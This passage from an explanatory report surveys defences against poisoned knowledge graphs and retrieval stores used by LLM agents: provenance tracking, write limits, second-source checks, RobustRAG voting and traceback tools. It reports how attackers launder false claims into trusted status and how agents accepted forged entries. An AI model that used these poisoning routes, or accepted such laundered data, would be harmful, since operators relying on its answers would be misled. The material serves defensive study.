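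These tests also assumed that the trust labels were correct. Karunanidhi describes a study by Louck in which an attacker gets a false claim labelled as trusted by disguising its origin. For example, the agent may summarise an untrusted page and save the summary as its own, or a trusted tool may repeat the claim. Louck argues that a system has to attach each claim to its original source when the claim is first written, and must not treat it as more trustworthy after later processing without independent confirmation.

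### Limiting who can write

Access control can stop some false entries from being written. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues mainly recommend making the agents' shared database connection read-only. This usually takes one change to the database settings, causes no false alarms, and works with any language model. The case for it is based on how database permissions work, not on an acceptance rate measured in a few trials.

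Giving an agent read-only access to the database only stops attackers from changing it through that agent. They can still publish a document that the import pipeline will read, compromise the pipeline, or take over an administrator's account. Solanki and colleagues list similar routes into their store of drone policies, including compromised synchronisation with another system and untrusted operators.

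Some agents also have good reasons to write to the graph. The manufacturer could let them submit changes to a separate queue, where a person or another program would approve them. The graph would then be handled more like companies' source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that a code change normally passes through review and leaves a permanent record of its author, whereas a change to the graph that describes the code may do neither.

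Permissions should also depend on what an entry can do. Letting an employee add audit reports is less risky than letting them add accreditations, because one accreditation can support hundreds of approvals. Triples that work as rules, such as (registered_supplier, subclass_of, approved_supplier), need the tightest limits.

For changes that get through, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend logging which user made each one. Software could then flag nodes created in an interactive session if the import pipeline normally creates them, or changes to security fields when nobody was working on a fix. This method detects false entries only after they are in the graph, so the agent may use them before anyone checks the log.

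A clean copy of the store makes unauthorised changes easy to find. Solanki and colleagues used one to score their experiments, marking as false any retrieved policy missing from it. An operator with an up-to-date clean copy could retrieve from that copy instead, but deciding which new policies belong in it is difficult.

### Checking with a second source

A false accreditation is much less useful to an attacker if the agent also checks the accreditation body's register. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested this kind of cross-check by giving agents a second tool, which searched the source code and reported that the invented input check did not exist. With only the graph, all three models accepted the false check every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it in none of ten trials, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of the eight trials that finished. Most often,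 the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation.

These are small numbers, and the second tool gave an unusually clear answer. In the researchers' earlier test with work items, the second source simply had no record of the input check, and the agent explained the gap away. A missing record is weak evidence when the source is known to be incomplete, so the manufacturer should check accreditations against a register meant to list every accredited firm.

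The second source also has to be independent. Suppose the graph and another database each have a 5% chance of being wrong about F. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if both copied the same web notice, both will be wrong 5% of the time, so their agreement is no extra evidence for F.

An attacker could try to corrupt both sources. For the invented input check, that would mean adding a file to the source code as well as nodes to the graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues expect this to be considerably harder because code changes go through review, but they did not test it.

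### Asking the agent to be more careful

The same researchers tested several defences that rely on the model's judgement. Instructing the models to verify every tool result independently, or to treat all outside data as possibly compromised, made no measurable difference. Their reasoning mentioned the instructions, but they still accepted the false data. In the main test they had no second source, so they could not have verified the data independently.

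When the graph's edit history showed that an earlier snapshot didn't contain the invented input check, the agents recognised the check as a recent addition and flagged it. The history did not help them catch changed properties. For those, the researchers suggest checking whether each edit matches a change in the code itself, but they have not tested this.

They also asked models to reconsider their answers, either with a general request to look for problems with the evidence or by asking whether an attacker might have inserted a particular node, which was in fact the false one. The table shows how often each request led the model to raise an alarm.

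| Model | General request, false data | General request, genuine data | Suspect named, false data from a tool | Suspect named, false data as pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 97% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 73% | 100% | 27% |

The general request was useless for detection because it raised as many alarms about genuine data as about false data. Naming the suspect entry worked well when the data came through a tool, but this requires already knowing which entry to suspect.

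The study also doesn't report how often the models wrongly doubt a genuine entry when it is named as suspect. A vague request was enough to make these models doubt sound data, so a specific accusation might too. Until somebody measures this, the high detection rates are only weak evidence that the models can tell a forged entry from a real one. The researchers add that their test tool returned the same data for every query, which may have made the models suspicious when they were asked to look again.

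### Limiting the influence of each passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method for comparing retrieved sources that gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness. A normal system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and then combines the answers.

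For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote among the answers that the retrieved passages support. Suppose it retrieves ten passages about F and the attacker controls one. Of the other nine, six support "lapsed" and three, which are older, support "accredited". The attacker can add only one vote to "accredited", so "lapsed" wins whatever the false passage contains. In general, the attacker can't change the result if the leading answer's margin among the other passages is larger than the number of passages the attacker controls.

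The guarantee can fail with two false passages. The second pushes another honest passage out of the top ten. If that passage supported "lapsed", the honest vote is five to three, and the attacker's two votes tie it at five each.

Free-text answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "F's accreditation has lapsed" and "F is no longer accredited", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. With the default settings and ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so one false passage can't introduce a word by itself. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word based on each passage, so no passage can add more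 than 1 to any word's total.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with one false passage in ten, using 100 questions from each question-answering dataset. It guaranteed a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. These guarantees hold whatever the attacker writes, even with full knowledge of the defence. In tests with actual attacks, which also covered biography writing, the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time with the defence, compared with 37% to 100% without it. When there was no attack, accuracy was usually close to that of an ordinary system, but biographies were often worse. Answers took about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

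The guarantee holds only when useful genuine passages outnumber false ones, and it fell to zero when five of the ten passages were false. This is a serious limitation for obscure subjects, because there may be only one genuine notice about a small auditing firm, for example, and an attacker can publish several false ones. False entries may also dominate what the system retrieves from a specialised store, as they did when Solanki and colleagues added five false policies.

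Newer work doesn't necessarily test harsher conditions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a method that combines the embeddings of several small samples of the retrieved texts. By default, its tests retrieve eight texts and make one of them false (20%, rounded down).

RobustRAG is also a poor fit for questions that need several facts. If one passage contains the fact that F audited S and another contains F's status, neither is enough on its own to determine whether S qualifies for approval. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining facts, and suggest splitting longer questions into single steps. RobustRAG is also harder to apply to GraphRAG, whose summaries may already mix genuine and false documents before retrieval begins, so separating the summaries would not separate their sources.

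### Tracing an error and repairing the damage

When a false entry gets through, someone has to trace the wrong answer back to it. In a logic program with provenance formulas, the formula lists the facts and rules that produced the answer, but the search is less direct for language models.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question that received a wrong answer. It retrieves the most relevant texts, identifies those responsible for the error, and then retrieves again, because removing one false text may bring up another that had ranked just below it. It stops when no false texts remain among the top results.

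Other methods try to locate the cause more precisely. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) scores how responsible each text is, using evidence from the retrieval and the model's response. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) finds the responsible passage, then the exact characters within it, which would help if an attacker had changed only a few words of a genuine document. *Needle-in-RAG* needs a log of what the system retrieved and answered, so an operator has to start logging before the attack.

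All three methods also need someone to notice a wrong answer. The false accreditation of an obscure firm might cause no complaint for months.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 42 papers that mainly study attacks on the knowledge base, but only four that mainly study protecting its integrity, recording provenance or tracing errors. Two of the four are RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?* The others are D-RAG, which spreads provenance and access control across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence.

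After finding and removing the false entry, the operator may also have to withdraw stored conclusions, retrain a link prediction model, or rebuild every GraphRAG description and summary that used the false document, depending on the system. A rule learner should run again only after the false approvals are gone from the database, since it could otherwise learn the false rule from them.

Restoring a backup is simpler, but it also removes every genuine change made since the backup. It is safe only if the backup predates the attack, and the manufacturer can't be sure of that without knowing when the false entry arrived. Source records help with both problems, because they show when the entry arrived and which later entries came from the same source.

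The manufacturer may also have ordered parts from S while the graph falsely listed S as approved, and correcting the graph won't cancel those orders. If the manufacturer records which approval each order relied on, it can at least find the affected orders and decide which deliveries to inspect.
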